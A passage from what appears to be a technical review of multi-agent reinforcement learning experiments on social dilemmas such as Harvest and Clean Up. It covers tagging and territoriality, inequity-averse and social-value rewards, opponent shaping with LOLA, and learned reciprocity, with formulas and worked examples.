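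In another experiment, twelve agents trained on the large map without the beam. Their sustainability was considerably lower than that of the agents with beams, and they often ran out of apples before the episode ended. This suggests that the agents with beams had not recovered by learning to pick more carefully, because the agents without beams should have been able to learn that too.

Perolat and colleagues next gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It learned to occupy a small part of the map, drive the others away and harvest sustainably there. The eleven others roamed more widely and mostly depleted the rest, but the tagger collected more apples than they did. In effect, it had turned part of a common-pool resource into private property, so any loss from overharvesting there fell on it alone, as it did for the lone agent on its small map. Human fishers and participants in laboratory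 experiments have also divided shared resources into territories.

Because this agent had an advantage its rivals lacked, the researchers gave every agent a beam again to see whether territories would emerge among equals. They built maps with four regions that differed in how easy they were to defend.

| Map | Inequality | Advantage of the first agent to learn exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One entrance to each region | High | Long, but temporary |
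| One entrance to each region, with one region richer | High | Lasted throughout training |
| Several entrances to each region | Low | None |
| No walls between regions | Low | None |

The first, third and fourth maps had the same number of apples in the same arrangement, so differences in their results come from the walls. A single doorway is easy to guard, and the first agent to learn to guard one took most of the reward for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up when the regions were equally productive, but they never did when one region had denser apples, which also grow back faster.

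Exclusion can thus preserve a resource while leaving most of the group with little of it. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) describes an alternative in which agents keep their ordinary rewards but all observe the same signal from the environment. It contrasts the high fairness of this arrangement with the inequality that territories can bring.

### When everyone tags

Perolat and colleagues also used Schelling diagrams to compare two types of agents, those that tag and those that do not. They plotted each type's average return against the number of non-taggers in the group, once early in training and once late.

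In the late diagram, from episode 3,000, taggers earned more than non-taggers whatever the mix. Tagging is therefore the dominant choice, and the only equilibrium is a group made up entirely of taggers. But the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers, so agents that each follow their own interest end up with more conflict than is best for the group.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain. A conference reviewer of the paper by Perolat and colleagues thought the curve looked higher at six, and asked how many runs were averaged in the training curves. On either reading, the best outcome is well inside the range, with some agents tagging and others not. If tagging only did harm, the group would do best with no taggers. The peak is probably intermediate because with too few taggers the group overharvests, and with too many the agents waste time fighting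 and leave apples unpicked.

The diagrams also show how one agent's choice affects the others. After 500 episodes, every agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the rest. At that stage tagging resembled a public good. It benefited the group by reducing the number of agents harvesting, but individual agents gained nothing from it and were learning to stop. By episode 3,000, the effect of a switch differed between taggers and non-taggers. If more than five agents were already non-taggers, an additional one raised the returns of the remaining taggers, who had one fewer tagging competitor, and lowered the returns of the other non-taggers.

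### Exclusion without a rule

Several features of the Harvest experiment count against the conclusion that the agents invented law enforcement, although a hit looks like a punishment and, in the late diagram, an additional tagger can even benefit agents that never fire.

If tagging were a form of enforcement that lowered the tagger's own reward, agents that left it to others, known as second-order free riders, would earn more than the taggers. In the diagram from late in training, they earned less at every mix of taggers and non-taggers. The taggers were pursuing their own gain, and any benefit to non-taggers was incidental.

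An agent also could not tell one rival from another, because it saw itself as blue and all the others as red. Its network had no memory of past behaviour, so it could at most have reacted to overharvesting it could see at that moment. A careful harvester next to an apple competes for it as much as a careless one does, and nothing in the results indicates that agents tagged those who emptied patches more often than those who picked with care.

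In a similar game with ten agents, Wu later measured something close to this, the share of shots aimed at agents with a bad reputation. An agent could earn a bad reputation by, for example, eating one of the last two apples in view. Plain learners, which had no information about reputations, aimed a smaller share of their shots at these agents than did any of the groups that Wu gave that information. Tagging can enforce a norm, but these learners did not learn to use it that way on their own.

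The agents also had no shared rule about territory. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) defines an institution as a system of rules, norms or beliefs that sets the "rules of the game" for a group. In Harvest, a boundary existed only where an agent was ready to shoot. No other agent accepted the owner's claim or helped to defend it, and an excluded agent could not earn admission by harvesting carefully.

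Harvest adds to the evidence from Gathering on whether conflict is an artifact. The researchers supplied the beam and a map that was easy to strip of apples, but they kept the growth rule fixed throughout training, so they did not adjust scarcity themselves. Aggression first disappeared, then returned after the agents' own harvesting had made apples scarce. This fits the claim that agents learn to fight in response to scarcity.

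In the human experiments that inspired the game, participants could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues argue that a time-out is more realistic because it affects play as well as scores. The same reviewer objected that it creates different incentives and asked for a comparison with penalties. The objection is sound, because a fined agent can go on harvesting, while a time-out reduces the pressure on the apples regardless of which agent it hits or what that agent has learned from it. The recovery in Harvest may therefore depend on a form of aggression that also limits harvesting.

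### Is trial and error enough?

Perolat and colleagues propose that trial-and-error learning alone may "sometimes be sufficient" to manage a commons. Their agents restored their harvest even though they couldn't bargain or build consensus, which is how human communities are usually thought to manage shared resources. Some nonhuman organisms also solve such problems.

Thousands of episodes of learning mostly reversed a decline that earlier learning had caused, and the mature agents harvested only slightly more than they had while wandering at random. The experiment included no group trained to maximise its joint harvest, so it does not show how much the agents were still losing to conflict.

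Later attempts to repeat the recovery have had mixed results. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* reports one run with deep Q-networks in which the collapse and recovery recurred. But when the same researchers switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, the agents collapsed and never recovered, even with longer training and different settings. The reward was the same both times, 1 for an apple and 0 for everything else, so the recovery depends at least partly on the learning method.

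The researchers offer a possible reason, which they did not test directly. PPO learns only from recent play, which contains almost no apples once every agent is overharvesting. A deep Q-network also learns from a store of older experience, which may still include episodes with plenty of apples.

Using a deep Q-network does not guarantee recovery either. Wu trained ten of them independently in a version of Harvest with a time-out beam and averaged the results over ten runs. The harvest peaked early at about 67 apples per agent, then declined to about 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, close to what a group would score if it emptied the map halfway through the episode. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, more than twice as long as Perolat and colleagues' agents had needed to reach maturity, so too little training is an unlikely explanation. But Wu's agents could see only five squares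 in each direction and had fewer rivals. Either difference might make it harder to learn that tagging is beneficial, but no experiment has separated their effects.

Hughes and colleagues ran a version with five agents, a different learning algorithm and a beam that fined its target without removing it. Ordinary learners did not find a good outcome for the group there either. This failure cannot be attributed to the fine alone because so much else differed from the original, but it is what one would expect if the original recovery came from temporarily removing harvesters.

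Trial and error restored the harvest in the original experiment and in one run of a reproduction, but it failed when researchers changed the learner or the details of the environment. Where it succeeded, the agents had help from a beam that the designers had provided.

Resets also helped the agents recover, because every episode began with a full set of apples. The agents stripped the map in episode after episode, from about the 900th to the 1,500th, before their harvest began to improve. A fishing community gets no such reset when its stock collapses. Without the resets, the agents would have had no apples left to fight over by the time they learned that fighting was worthwhile.

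*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) describes a simulation without such resets, in which agents evolve while living off a shared resource. As the population grew, the resource shrank toward collapse. A little spontaneous regrowth, which can start a new patch on bare ground, made the decline less severe. Harvest's growth rule allows no spontaneous regrowth, so once its agents had exhausted the resource, only a reset could restore it.

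## Experiments that change what agents are rewarded for

The agents in Harvest earned rewards only from apples, so they held back only when other agents forced them to. A more direct test of what causes overharvesting or free riding keeps the world and the learning algorithm fixed and changes the reward. Researchers add a term that depends on how well the other agents are doing, then see whether the behavior goes away. If it does, the agents were capable of cooperating in that world, but their original reward did not lead them to do so. Hughes and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2018, using a version of Harvest and a new game called Clean Up.

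### The rules of Clean Up

Five agents share a map with an apple field and, some distance away, a river. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. On each step, new waste has an even chance of appearing in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples appear more slowly as waste builds up, and stop appearing at 40%. Every episode starts just past that point, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned. To clean, an agent has to leave the field for the river and fire a cleaning beam at nearby waste. Cleaning earns no reward, and any agent can eat the apples that result.

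In both games the agents also have a fining beam. A hit reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, but the target stays in play, so the shooter gets no time alone with the apples. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) found that selfish agents fire so often early in training that the group's total reward is negative, then quickly learn to stop. This supports the view that agents in the earlier games attacked because removing a rival increased their own reward. The selfish agents still do badly as a group after they stop firing, because they overharvest in one game and neglect the river in the other.

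### A reward that counts inequality

Hughes and colleagues took their added term from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. In a game with a single choice, the model compares the players' payoffs directly. In a game of 1,000 steps this would be mostly noise, because two agents rarely eat on the same step. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

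eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Agent i then learns from

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

where N is the number of agents and the sums run over all the others. The weight α penalizes being behind, and β penalizes being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt, although nothing in the formula requires an agent to feel either. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

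In an invented example with two agents and γλ = 0.9, agent A eats an apple on each of three steps while agent B cleans. A's running total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and B's is 0. If A dislikes being ahead, with β = 0.05, its reward for the third apple is 1 − 0.05 × 2.71 = 0.86. If B dislikes being behind, with α = 5, its reward on that step is −5 × 2.71 = −13.55.

Suppose A eats nothing on the fourth step. Its total decays to 2.44, and B's reward is −12.2 if B does nothing. If B fines A instead, A's total drops to −47.6 and B's to −1. B is no longer behind, so its reward is only the −1 penalty for firing, which is 11.2 better than doing nothing. The added term has made punishment rewarding in itself, even though B gains no apples.

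The penalty for being ahead is tiny on each step, but it recurs until the apple fades from the total or the others catch up. In the example, if an agent stays ahead, the penalties for each apple eventually add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 apples, before discounting. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used a fading factor of 0.975. With that value, the penalties would total two apples, and the agent would do better not to eat.

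### Being ahead and being behind

In Clean Up, ordinary learners failed to keep the river clean. When all five agents were penalized for getting more reward than the others, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's return was high. Cleaning grows apples for the others to eat, so an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, and it learns this quickly through trial and error.

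However, nearly all the agents in a group must share the aversion for it to work. Hughes and colleagues describe these agents as "quite exploitable", because a selfish agent among them can eat the apples without cleaning. They also give an argument for why numbers matter. Suppose that over a short period a free rider earns d, a cleaner earns c, and a share p of the group cleans. The free rider is then ahead of the group's average by p(d − c). If each unit of that lead reduces its reward by w, free riding is worse than cleaning once w × p exceeds 1. With w = 3, more than a third of the group must already be cleaning. Early play in Clean Up produces several cleaners, but in Harvest agents first learn to grab apples. This may be why the same aversion brought only a small improvement in Harvest, even when all five agents had it.

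Disliking being behind did not help in Clean Up, where fines discourage free riding without making cleaning more attractive. In Harvest it worked much better than disliking being ahead. One such agent among five was enough to make the apples last longer, because it fined agents that overharvested. The timing of the fines helped, since an agent that grabs apples pulls ahead at once and so is fined while it is still overharvesting.

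The group ate many more apples, but punishment on this scale destroyed so much reward through fines that the group's total return rose far less. Hughes and colleagues point out that people in laboratory experiments also lose a lot to punishment.

They also tested the two aversions in small games with two agents in separate rooms. In one, an agent could press a button to send its own uneaten apples to the other. In another, an agent with fewer apples could press a button to destroy the other agent's apples. Ordinary learners never pressed either button. Agents that disliked being ahead gave apples away, leaving fewer for themselves, and agents that disliked being behind destroyed apples they could not have eaten. The aversion to being behind, which preserved the commons in Harvest, is therefore also a motive for spite. Whether it helps depends on whether the agents that are ahead are the ones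 doing damage.

### What happens when the penalty comes late

Any learner has difficulty linking an act, such as stripping a patch of apples, to a loss that comes much later. This is called the credit assignment problem. Inequity aversion might help simply by providing an earlier signal. To test this, Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity penalties. In Clean Up, the penalty for being ahead then no longer helped. In Harvest, effective policing emerged only if the penalty for being behind coincided with the overharvesting.

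The timing of the term clearly matters, so ordinary learners may fail partly because they cannot connect their actions with distant results. If so, the learning method causes some of the failure attributed to selfish rewards. How much is uncertain, because a late penalty not only removes an early warning but can also fall on an agent that overate some time ago and is now cleaning, which teaches it to stop cleaning. Delay would therefore undermine the term even if the term worked entirely by changing which behaviour brings more reward.

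### Rewards for influence

Researchers have tried adding many other rewards, including ones for having a good reputation and for punishing what the rest of the group punishes. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. This reward is unusual because it doesn't depend on the other agents' earnings.

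At each step, the method compares the probabilities of another agent's next actions, given what the influencer did, with their average over everything the influencer might have done instead. The reward is the difference between the two distributions, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If another agent would head for the field with probability 0.5 on average, but 0.8 after the influencer's action, the influencer receives 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19, multiplied by a weight.

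In the basic version, only some of the five agents receive this reward, and the calculation uses the other agents' networks. A second version gives agents a channel for sending symbols and rewards influential messages. In a third, each agent learns to predict the others from their observed behaviour. The table shows the groups' final collective rewards and includes the earlier inequity aversion result for comparison.

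| Added reward | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the ordinary learners, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. In one Clean Up group, an influencer moved only when it was pursuing an apple. Agents that could not see the field could tell from its movements whether there were apples to eat, which gave it influence over them.

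Since the term doesn't reward agents for what others earn, it probably helped by improving coordination. Like the delay experiment, this suggests that more than selfishness held ordinary learners back. But influence need not be benign, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge, and their results are for the best settings they found. They also discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. Those runs had very high totals because the remaining agents had one fewer competitor, and the original Harvest agents recovered for a similar reason.

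### Mixing selfish and altruistic agents

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists competitive people, who want to come out ahead, prosocial people, who want the total to be large, and altruists, who want the others to do well. McKee and colleagues turned the idea into a reward by describing each division as an angle:

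θᵢ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° for an agent that gets everything, 45° when rewards are divided equally, and 90° for an agent that gets nothing while the others earn. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to its distance from that target. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. Equality here is the measure from the original Harvest study, where 1 means equal returns.

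| Target angles | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Clean Up return | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

A preference for equal shares barely helped in Clean Up, which is understandable because five agents with no apples are perfectly equal. McKee and colleagues also chose the weight of the added term by testing populations of pure altruists, and a different weight might have worked better for the 45° agents.

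Pure altruists, which were rewarded only when other agents ate apples, produced a lot but divided it unequally. Some agents still had to eat the apples, so a few specialized in eating while most specialized in serving the group. Jaques and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained agents on the group's total reward. In Clean Up, every solution that scored more than 20 left at least one agent with nothing.

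McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the mixed populations' better results. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because they did not train a uniform population at 75°. The best mixed population differs from the pure altruists in its average angle as well as its variety. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing helped only a little.

### Unequal agents and hidden rewards

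All of these experiments gave every agent the same abilities and the same reward for an apple. In Demir and colleagues' ten-agent Harvest, however, an apple was worth 0.5 to half of the agents and 1.5 to the other half. The beam again removed its target from play. Low-reward agents with inequity aversion were bound to fall behind even if everyone behaved well, and the resulting penalty was so heavy that they stopped moving. With a 45° target angle, low-reward agents instead aimed their beams at the high-reward ones, which narrowed the gap.

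To fix this, Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's running total to its position between its lowest and highest totals so far, and had the agents compare those positions. They also gave a heavier social term to agents with more power over the environment, and let agents pass on estimates of one another's standing when they meet, so that no agent needs to see everyone's rewards. With these changes, the targeted attacks stopped and the apples lasted longer. However, an agent that others have always kept away from the apples has only ever had low totals, so it may appear to be doing well when it gets close to the highest of them.

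Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with concern for equality in one formula. For two agents it is

u = (a × Rₛ^ρ + (1 − a) × Rₒ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Rₛ is the agent's own future return, Rₒ is the other's, a is the weight on its own return, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. In Clean Up they used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With 20 apples to divide, an equal split is then worth 10 to the agent, giving everything away is worth 3.4, and keeping everything is worth 0.05.

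They tested this on two agents whose cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents and none for selfish ones. Among the selfish pairs, one agent cleaned the river and the other ate in all ten runs. The formula therefore replaced an unfair division of labour with a shared one, and raised the pair's return from 0.12 to 0.31 per step. Work is also easiest to share in a pair, since each agent has only one possible free rider to deal with.

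Most of these methods let agents read one another's rewards, which people and rival companies cannot do. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) instead gave each agent a model of its own reward, which it learned from experience and applied to what it saw others do. An agent that has eaten apples can then estimate what an apple is worth to another. In Clean Up with five agents, each agent in the most productive group had the others' true rewards added to its own. That group collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A group that combined estimated rewards with inequity aversion collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent ate about a fifth of them and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

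That group also used a forecast of what each agent would earn later. Without one, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has been cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for both. This can stop agents from eating. When Mohamed and colleagues retrained the original inequity-averse agent with PPO, the algorithm that had failed to reproduce the recovery in Harvest, the agents in Clean Up stopped eating if the penalty for being ahead was strong. In a seven-agent Harvest, inequity-averse agents nearly stopped harvesting or fined one another until the group's average return was −1,935. The 2018 success therefore depended on the learning algorithm and the settings as well as on inequity aversion.

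When agents could see only the area around them, their forecasts of the others' prospects were inaccurate, and cooperation based on inequity aversion collapsed. Estimating others' rewards from one's own experience also works best when everyone values the same things. Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild departure from that condition, in which two of five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest, and the method still divided the returns more evenly than using the true rewards did.

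### Who would install such a reward?

McKee and colleagues borrow a distinction from social psychology between the "given matrix", which contains the game's payoffs, and the "effective matrix", which contains those payoffs as each player values them. Suppose the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and each agent adds *a* times the other's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*. When *a* is above one third, cooperating is better in both cases, so the agents no longer face a dilemma.

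Whether the conflict occurs depends on a line in the reward function, which is a fair reason to think it is an artifact. But the same experiments also count against that view, because the ordinary agents were not rewarded for overharvesting or free riding in themselves. They were rewarded for their own apples, as a fishing crew is paid for its own catch, and at least with these algorithms, that was enough to ruin the harvest or leave the river dirty.

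The game's original payoffs matter again when agents have owners. Suppose two owners each decide whether to install the added term in their agent's reward, and each keeps only the original payoff its agent earns. The owners then face the original Prisoner's Dilemma, with installing the term as the cooperative choice, and each earns more by leaving it out, whatever the other does.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues were interested in evolution, but their experiment bears on this choice. They let the added term evolve instead of designing it themselves. Each of 50 agents had a tiny second network, with evolved weights, that turned everyone's recent rewards into an extra reward. Agents learned within their lifetimes, and those that earned more passed on their settings. Without the added reward, groups of five ended with 0 in Clean Up and about 400 in Harvest, which is what they get by collecting apples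 as fast as they can.

When the researchers matched agents at random and selected them on their own earnings, the evolved rewards made no difference in Clean Up and only a moderate one in Harvest. Rewards that led agents to help others did not spread, because the agents that had them gave up earnings while their partners got much of the benefit.

Two changes produced cooperation. In one, the researchers ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and matched those of similar rank, so cooperators mostly met cooperators. This worked only with the evolved rewards, and it depends on a reliable signal of who cooperates. In the other, they matched agents at random but gave all five players in an episode the same reward network, and selected these networks on the group's total earnings. They still selected the players' policies on individual earnings. These groups did about as well as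 groups with the hand-designed inequity aversion from 2018. No player could gain an advantage by swapping the shared reward for a selfish one, because the researchers assigned it to all five.

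## Experiments that change the learning method or the environment

Researchers can also keep each agent's reward selfish and change the learning algorithm, the other agents or the environment. If the agents then cooperate, selfish rewards were not enough to cause the conflict.

### Nine games with a newer algorithm

SocialJax, the suite by Guo and colleagues, contains nine worlds, most of them adapted from an older suite called Melting Pot. Training agents on a simple game for a billion steps takes about three hours in SocialJax, compared with 150 hours or more in Melting Pot. The researchers trained agents with PPO and varied how much other agents' rewards counted relative to an agent's own. The table gives the group returns when other agents' rewards counted for nothing, half as much as an agent's own, and as much as its own. It also gives the main motive for defecting in each world's Schelling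 diagram.

| World | Cooperative behaviour | Motive to defect | Own reward only | Others count half | Others count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Leave the other agent's coins | Fear | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | Let apples regrow | Fear | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | The same, in two rooms with one door each | Fear | 71 | 311 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | The same, with two doors to each room | Fear | 69 | 292 | 342 |
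| Mushrooms | Eat mushrooms that reward the others | Fear | 232 | 415 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | Give away tokens, which triples them | Fear | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| Clean Up | Clean the river | Greed | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Mine gold together, not iron alone | Greed | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collect "cooperate" tokens | Greed | 144 | 260 | 227 |

All nine diagrams show a social dilemma, and in all nine worlds selfish agents earned less than agents that shared one reward. In Harvest: Open, selfish agents left fewer than one apple on average, compared with about 24 for agents with a shared reward. Apples in this version grow back at most a quarter as fast as in the 2017 game, and the learning algorithm is different, so overharvesting does not depend on the original settings. The nine worlds are weaker evidence that dilemmas are common, because the designers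 chose them to show social dilemmas. In Coop Mining, for example, they set how fast ores reappear to make the game a dilemma.

The diagrams also show the type of dilemma less reliably than they show that one exists. In Coins, an agent earns 1 for any coin it takes, and the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour. An agent loses nothing by taking the other's coins, which suggests greed, and Guo and colleagues class the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet in their diagram, an agent does better by cooperating when the other agent cooperates. This may be because the trained defectors differ from the cooperators in more than which coins they take.

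In Clean Up, giving agents a common goal did not ensure that they learned how to reach it. Groups did better when agents counted others' rewards half as much as their own than when they counted them equally, probably because a fully shared reward makes it difficult for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped. Agents trained with another algorithm, which learns to estimate the whole team's return, cleaned only about 14 river tiles, compared with about 9 for selfish PPO agents and about 110 for PPO agents with a shared reward.

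### Anticipating the other agent's next update

Independent learners ignore how their behaviour affects what the others learn. To address this, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Each agent keeps its selfish reward but estimates how changing its policy would alter the other agent's next update. Methods that steer another agent's learning in this way are called opponent shaping.

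Suppose each agent's policy has a single adjustable number, θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁, with θ₂ held fixed. LOLA adds a term:

change in θ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

Here δ is agent 1's step size and η is the step size it assumes for agent 2. The added term multiplies what agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy by how agent 1's policy affects the direction of that change.

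The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 gives a simple illustration. In each round a player gets 1 point, plus 3 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability q. Agent 1 copies agent 2's last move with probability p and otherwise defects, so it cooperates with probability pq. Leaving aside the first round and discounting, the average payoffs are V₁ = 1 + 3q − pq and V₂ = 1 + 3pq − q. With p and q both at 0.5, η at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, one LOLA update of p goes as follows:

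1. Copying more often costs agent 1 some cooperation now. The slope of V₁ with respect to p is −q, or −0.5.
2. Agent 1 would gain if agent 2 cooperated more. The slope of V₁ with respect to q is 3 − p, or 2.5.
3. Agent 2's own slope is 3p − 1, so raising p by one unit would raise that slope by 3.
4. The added term is 0.2 × 2.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the total is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.
5. Agent 1 raises p by 0.1 × 1, from 0.5 to 0.6.

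An ordinary learner would use only the −0.5 and lower p to 0.45. If p keeps falling and drops below one third, agent 2 loses by cooperating and learns to defect. Agent 1's behavior also depends on the assumed η. When both agents always cooperate, the total is +0.2 if η is 0.2, so agent 1 keeps copying, but −0.4 if η is 0.1, so agent 1 begins to defect.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. In 81% of the LOLA runs, the agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. The next table shows one agent's payoff for each pairing of methods.

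| | Other agent learns ordinarily | Other agent uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earned more with LOLA whichever method the other agent used, so an owner who cares only about the original payoffs would choose LOLA but would not add an altruistic reward. Against a LOLA agent, a more elaborate version that assumes the other agent uses LOLA earned no more than LOLA itself.

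LOLA's main drawback is that its basic form needs the other agent's network weights and payoffs. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's weights, but only about 60% were when they had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour. Picking up coins indiscriminately would give 50%. LOLA also assumes that the other agent learns in the ordinary way, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return, and notes that LOLA can move agents away from stable solutions.

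In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the need for access to the other agent's internals by training a network to act as the update rule. After each match, the network takes both players' actions and its own agent's rewards as input and adjusts that agent's policy. It had the best average score in a tournament covering Coins and four small repeated games. But training gave 40% of the weight to games between two agents using the rule, and in those games the researchers credited each agent with the average of the two agents' returns. The rule's cooperation with copies of itself therefore does not come from selfish training alone.

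An agent can also use shaping to exploit the other agent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports mutual cooperation between language-model agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but only after the researchers changed the shaping agent's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward.

### Learning to return good and bad treatment

Tit-for-tat is easy to define for a payoff table, but Clean Up has no single move to copy. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained "imitators" to match how well another agent, the "innovator", treated them. The innovator had an ordinary selfish reward.

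An imitator learns how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's own expected return. It adds up these effects over recent steps, giving older ones less weight, to get a "niceness" score. It scores its own behaviour the same way and loses reward in proportion to the squared difference between the two scores. In Coins, the learned score averaged −0.35 when a player took the other player's coin and was close to the correct value of zero when it took its own coin.

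With four imitators, the innovator in Clean Up learned to go to the river sometimes, and several imitators followed it there to clean. In Harvest, the group first picked all the apples, then learned to make them last longer. Simply copying the innovator's typical actions did not help, because the innovator then could not learn that behaving well led others to do the same.

The conflict thus disappeared for an agent with an unchanged reward and an ordinary learning algorithm because the agents around it had changed. However, the other four agents had an added reward and saw everything the innovator saw and did. The method also requires all agents to have the same actions and payoffs. In Coins, it performed much worse than an older method that first trains one fully cooperative and one fully defecting policy, then switches between them. Eccles and colleagues think such abrupt switching gives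 the other agent a clearer signal to learn from.

### Valuing an outcome from the other side

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) combines that kind of switching with policies learned during play. The agent never sees the other agent's reward, so it judges how the other is doing by using its own value estimates as if the two had changed places.

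Let Q(a, b) be the agent's estimate of its own return when it plays a and the other plays b. A separate network predicts the other agent's reply to a, written b̂. The agent then learns a cooperative policy from

Q(a, b) + α × Q(b̂, a),

where the second term is what the agent itself would earn in the other's position, and α is a weight. In a single round of the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, the second term equals the payoff it expects the other to get, so the agent values the game as an altruistic one does. With α = 1, it cooperates whatever it expects the other to do, which makes it easy to exploit. Against an ordinary PPO agent it earned 0.7 per round, while the PPO agent earned 3.7.

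The agent therefore also learns a hostile policy, by subtracting the second term instead of adding it. To decide when to use this policy, it keeps a running total of how much less the other agent's moves give it than a cooperative partner's would have. With the same payoffs, each defection against a cooperating agent adds 3 points to the total, so with a threshold of 5, the second defection in a row makes the agent switch to the hostile policy. After a fixed number of steps, it resets the total and cooperates again.

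The table shows the combined reward per round when a PPO agent played a copy of itself or the switching agent, while both agents were still learning.

| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO and the switching agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and gains by naming one slightly lower than the other player's. The results for the new agent paired with a PPO agent are more informative than those for two copies of the new agent. The new agent's cooperative policy roughly maximises the pair's combined return, so it resembles the altruistic rewards of earlier experiments even though it uses only the agent's own payoffs. The PPO agent had a purely selfish objective but learned to cooperate because its partner punished defection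 within the same game.

Results were much weaker in a two-agent version of Clean Up on a four-by-five grid. Two PPO agents scored 14 together, a PPO agent and the switching agent scored 16, and a PPO agent and the always-cooperative agent scored 18, with a spread of 2 to 5 points around each figure. The PPO agent cleaned somewhat more when its partner could punish it, but the punishment removes an agent from play, and with it a possible cleaner. So far, the method works for two agents that both see the whole world and each other's actions, and that face the same kind of choice. Their payoffs need not be equal, because the method also succeeded in versions of the three small games where one player's payoffs differed from the other's.

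### Policies written as code

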